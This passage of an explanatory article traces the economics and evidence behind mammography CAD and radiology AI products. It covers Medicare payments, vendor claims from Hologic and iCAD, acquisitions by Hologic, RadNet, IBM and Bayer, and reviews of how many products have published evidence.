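CAD was used on about 5% of Medicare's screening mammograms in 2001, 27% in 2003 and, according to Ridley in *Study finds rapid growth in mammo CAD utilization*, nearly three in four by 2008. The timing fits the payment explanation but does not prove it. Nafziger points out that the fee was not pure profit, because staff had to feed films into a digitiser and radiologists had to review the marks. Digital machines removed the digitising step, and by 2007 about 90% of them shipped with CAD, so new equipment may explain the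 later growth as much as the fee does.

The Los Angeles Times' *High-tech mammogram tool doesn’t boost cancer detection, study shows* (2015) puts the national cost of CAD at $400 million or more a year. Masud and colleagues cite $33.7 million for 2008, but that covers only Medicare fees for screening CAD. If 90% of the 39 million mammograms a year involved CAD, $400 million works out at about $11 each, which is plausible because by 2015 Medicare paid about $7 per use and private insurers' rates could be $20 or more. Fenton's estimate, $1 in every $10,000 of a $3 trillion health system, comes to $300 million. Both national totals seem to cover only the fees, not the extra tests that false marks led to.

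### A spellchecker with warnings

In the 2008 manual for the film version of ImageChecker, Hologic, which owned the product by then, compares it to a spellchecker and states that it can lead to earlier detection of "up to 23.4%" of cancers. The manual also describes the product's limits within a few pages of these claims.

| Promise | Limit in the same manual |
|---|---|
| Works like a spellchecker for medical images | Leaves some suspicious areas unmarked, and a missing mark should not stop a radiologist from investigating a finding |
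| Draws attention to areas that may need a second look | Marked areas may be harmless, and the radiologist must judge them on the original image |
| Can lead to earlier detection of up to 23.4% of cancers | Results may depend on how a practice works, so each site should monitor its own |

The comparison with a spellchecker is too favorable to computer-aided detection, because a writer can look up a doubtful word in seconds, whereas a radiologist may need a biopsy to find out whether a mark was right.

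The 23.4% is a share of the cancers that screening already finds in women who had a mammogram 9 to 24 months earlier, not an increase in the number of cancers found. Of 100 such cancers, the software might have helped a radiologist find up to 23 at the earlier examination. Like the similar estimate for MammoReader, this is a possible gain that depends on the radiologist acting on the mark. When seven clinics installed ImageChecker, their cancer detection rate hardly changed.

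Hologic sensibly advised each site to monitor its own results, but this was hard to do because a single site sees too few cancers to confirm a gain of a few percentage points in sensitivity.

R2's rival iCAD claimed a smaller benefit in stronger language. In its annual report for 2016, *Form 10-K* (2017), iCAD told investors that screening misses an estimated 20% or more of breast cancers, that more than half of these misses are observational errors, and that CAD "has been proven" to reduce the risk of such errors by as much as 20%. These figures imply about two extra cancers detected in every 100 (100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2), whereas R2's figures from 1998 had implied about 13. A gain of two in 100 would hardly show in a study with a few hundred cancers. iCAD filed the report well after the large 2015 analysis had found no improvement with CAD on any measure.

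### Hologic buys R2, and the evidence arrives

In April 2006 Hologic, which makes mammography machines, agreed to buy R2 for $220 million in shares (Hologic, 2006). This gave it CAD software to sell with its machines. R2 had more than 2,500 installations worldwide, over 1,000 of them digital. Hologic estimated the mammography CAD industry's 2005 sales at about $100 million, less than half the price of R2. The purchase closed on 13 July 2006.

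Fenton's first study appeared less than nine months later, on 5 April 2007, and Hologic's shares opened $4 lower. Hologic executives objected in Diagnostic Imaging's *Hologic execs assail CAD study as flawed* (2007) that only seven of the 43 facilities had used CAD, so the study compared 31,186 readings with it against 398,159 without. They also said that those seven had on average only seven months' experience with the software, so their radiologists were still learning to use it. iCAD added that the study had tested software released five to nine years earlier, according to Health Imaging's *iCAD comments on NEJM study that knocks CAD*.

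The first objection is weak because the study's best comparison was of the same seven facilities before and after they installed CAD. The learning objection was reasonable, and Ferris Hall, a Harvard radiologist who wrote the journal's editorial, shared it. But the 2015 analysis found no benefit even when it excluded each radiologist's first year of CAD use. It also used newer, digital mammograms, which addresses much of the complaint about old software.

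Hologic also cited at least 30 favourable studies. Many studies from that period asked a radiologist to record an opinion, look at the marks and then record a second opinion. If radiologists follow the rule that the second look can only add findings, such a study counts the cancers found because of marks but not those missed because a radiologist relied on the software. Andy Smith, a Hologic imaging scientist, argued that talking to radiologists was a better guide than statistics. But radiologists remember the cancers that marks revealed and usually don't learn about those they missed because the software didn't mark them.

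Sales had run well ahead of the evidence, which then had little effect on use. ODS, an insurer in Oregon, decided to stop paying for CAD after the 2007 study, then reversed that decision so that it could wait for more research, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD still not out of the woods despite Oregon payor's reversal*. The expectation in *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2017) was that facilities would abandon CAD as negative results accumulated, but the share of digital facilities using it was 91.4% in the first survey, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016, as Radiology Business reports. Taylor and colleagues give 92% as the share of all screening mammograms read with CAD in 2016, but the survey counted facilities, some of which may not have used the software on every examination.

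Debra Monticciolo, who chaired the American College of Radiology's breast-imaging commission, told the Seattle Times in 2015 that most radiologists would not feel much affected by losing CAD. Stephen Feig of the University of California, Irvine, defended CAD because it helped to find DCIS, which he called "real cancers". Fenton asked Congress to end the Medicare benefit for CAD.

### The separate fee disappears

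The separate fee ended in January 2017, when the American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes, merged CAD into the codes for mammography. Its reason, unlike Fenton's, was that clinics now typically used the two together, a practice the fee had encouraged. AMA's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016) describes the combination as the "current standard of care".

Medicare's codes now cover mammography "including CAD when performed", according to a notice from HHS, the US health department, so a clinic receives the same amount with or without the software. Medicare raised the basic fee for a screening mammogram, but by less than clinics lost in CAD payments, according to AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?*.

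Bundling removes the extra payment for running the software on each mammogram, but clinics have little reason to switch off a program they already own. It also makes a better program harder to sell, because replacing the old one earns the clinic nothing extra. The last of the three facility surveys was in March 2016, so it cannot show whether clinics dropped CAD after the change.

### iCAD: from scanners to RadNet

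iCAD began in 1984 as Howtek, a maker of image scanners. In 2002 it bought the company behind MammoReader and took its present name, and at the end of 2003 it merged with the company that sold Second Look. It then owned two of the three mammography CAD businesses with FDA approval. Sales rose from $6.5 million in 2003 to $23.3 million in 2004, partly through the merger. The chief executive also credited a programme called ClickCAD, which charged clinics a fee per procedure, according to AuntMinnie's *iCAD posts record Q4* (2005). With Medicare paying clinics by the procedure, a clinic could use ClickCAD without first finding the money for a system.

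Income of this kind depends on billing codes. iCAD also sold a radiation treatment for skin cancer, and in May 2015 a Medicare contractor told doctors to bill for it under a different code. The company reported that the resulting uncertainty reduced its revenue in both 2015 and 2016, and it wrote down the value of the business. Its sales of digital and MRI CAD products also fell, from $11.2 million in 2015 to $8.7 million in 2016, before the separate mammography fee ended. Sales then recovered in part, and in the last quarter of 2017, the first year without the fee, total detection revenue was $1.1 million higher than a year earlier. By then iCAD had a product for tomosynthesis, or 3D mammography, which gives radiologists many more images to read, and it marketed the product partly as a way to save time.

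In July 2025 RadNet, which runs a large chain of American imaging centres, completed its purchase of iCAD, a maker of software for reading mammograms, through its subsidiary DeepHealth. Because RadNet also reads mammograms, it can compare the software's output with what happened to its own patients, which few vendors can do. But it also has a financial interest in the results, so independent tests such as the Swiss comparison of ProFound AI on three machines matter more than before.

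### IBM and the image archive

IBM entered the field by buying Merge Healthcare, whose systems for storing and managing scans were used at more than 7,500 US sites. It announced the $1 billion purchase in August 2015. According to IBM's *Watson to Gain Ability to “See” with Planned $1B Acquisition of Merge* (2015), Merge's customers would be able to compare new images with a patient's earlier ones and with those of similar patients, and Watson, IBM's AI system, would help clinicians identify anomalies.

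IBM's Watson Health business failed within a few years. *What Happened to Watson Health?*, an article in Communications of the ACM by the software architect Doug Meil, describes pressure to replace working technology with IBM's own products. It also describes a plan to rebuild every acquired product in IBM's cloud, which left little effort for improving what customers already used. Meil has also written a memoir about Explorys, a health data company that IBM bought the same year as Merge. Explorys customers began to cancel in 2017, and large layoffs followed in May 2018. Meil's evidence concerns Explorys, so Merge's experience may have been different.

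IBM released an imaging product, Imaging AI Orchestrator, late in 2021. About two months later it agreed to sell much of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The price was reportedly more than $1 billion, according to AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*. IBM had paid a total of $3.6 billion to acquire Merge and Truven, according to TechTarget's figures. Francisco Partners named the new company Merative, which still sells Merge's systems and added its own AI layer, MergeIQ, in 2026.

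The archive outlasted IBM's plans for it, probably because it is so hard to replace. Moving years of patients' scans to another supplier is slow and risky, so hospitals tend to stay when the archive changes owner. They may then find that the easiest AI tools to install are the ones their archive supplier offers. CAD customers had a milder version of this problem in the 2000s. Hologic warned in its manual that some workstations could display only part of ImageChecker's output, and it recommended workstations that used a marking scheme it had authorised. A radiologist with an incompatible workstation could lose features the hospital had paid for. Before buying, a hospital can ask for results in a standard format that any viewer can show, and for a written right to export its images and the software's results.

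### Bayer leaves the platform business

Most current products look for one finding or a small group of them, and each needs a contract, a connection to the hospital's systems and its own monitoring. If a hospital ran ten products, each updated twice a year, its staff would have 20 updates a year to check. Platforms that connect many products through one installation are meant to take over part of this work.

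Bayer, which sells the contrast dyes used in scans, began working with the platform company Blackford Analysis in 2020, launched its own platform, Calantic, in 2022 and bought Blackford in 2023. Bayer called AI the "fastest growing segment" of radiology, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Bayer acquires AI solutions provider Blackford Analysis*. In September 2025 Bayer confirmed that it was closing both Calantic and Blackford. Ridley (2025), in *Major shake-up looms for AI platform sector*, reports that Blackford offered more than 150 applications from over 60 developers at the time.

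Bayer said it had weighed the market, the technology and its customers' needs, and would honour existing contracts. Umar Ahmed of Signify Research, a market research firm, blamed slow adoption, difficult IT work and payment that "remains narrow in scope". He also thought platforms had added cost and complexity. Another analyst told Ridley that only massive use could justify a platform's 30% fee. Offering 150 applications does not produce that much use if each covers only a small share of a hospital's scans. Products that cover many findings would reduce the number of contracts but are much harder to test.

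Hospitals that accessed their software through Blackford have to reconnect it another way. A buyer can limit this risk by signing directly with the developers of the products it depends on most, or by agreeing in advance how those products will keep running if the platform closes.

### Who pays now

Medicare has no general payment for AI in radiology, so hospitals mostly pay for subscriptions out of their own budgets and hope to recover the cost through faster work or more patients. One exception came in 2020, when Medicare agreed to a temporary add-on of up to $1,040 per patient for Viz.AI's stroke software. About 24 full add-ons would cover a hypothetical subscription of $25,000 a year. As with mammography CAD, the payment was for using the software, whether or not the patient was treated sooner. The Houston trial, which showed that treatment could start sooner, came out in 2023.

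Patients sometimes pay for AI directly. For example, RadNet's centres have offered women an AI-supported mammogram reading for about $40. Charging patients lets a clinic introduce new software without waiting for insurers, but each woman must then judge evidence that specialists still dispute, and women who cannot afford the fee go without. In 2015 Joann Elmore, a researcher at the University of Washington, argued that women should not have to pay for CAD. Trained networks have produced better results than the CAD she was discussing, although the strongest results come from European programmes where two radiologists read each mammogram.

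### How much evidence buyers can find

*Artificial intelligence in radiology: 173 commercially available products and their scientific evidence* (Antonissen et al., 2025) counted the peer-reviewed studies of products with a CE mark. The share of products with at least one study rose from 36% of 100 products in 2020 to 66% of 173 in 2023. Only 31% had a study that examined effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs and not just accuracy, up from 18%. Fewer than half of the papers were independent of the vendor. The search ended in March 2023, before many of today's products and versions existed.

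The American record has similar gaps. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed 903 devices, most of them for radiology, and found a reported clinical performance study for 505. Makers may have run tests that they did not publish, so a missing study does not mean that a product works badly. But without a reported study, the buyer can rely only on the maker's claims, much as clinics did in 1998.

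A hospital can make up for some of this by running a product on its own scans without using the output in care before signing a long contract, and by asking the vendor for results from the same version and the same scanners. Paying the vendor by results would be fairer than paying per scan, but it works only for outcomes that a single hospital can measure. Time to treatment for stroke patients or the recall rate might be suitable. The number of cancers found would not be, because one hospital finds too few a year to distinguish a product's effect from chance.
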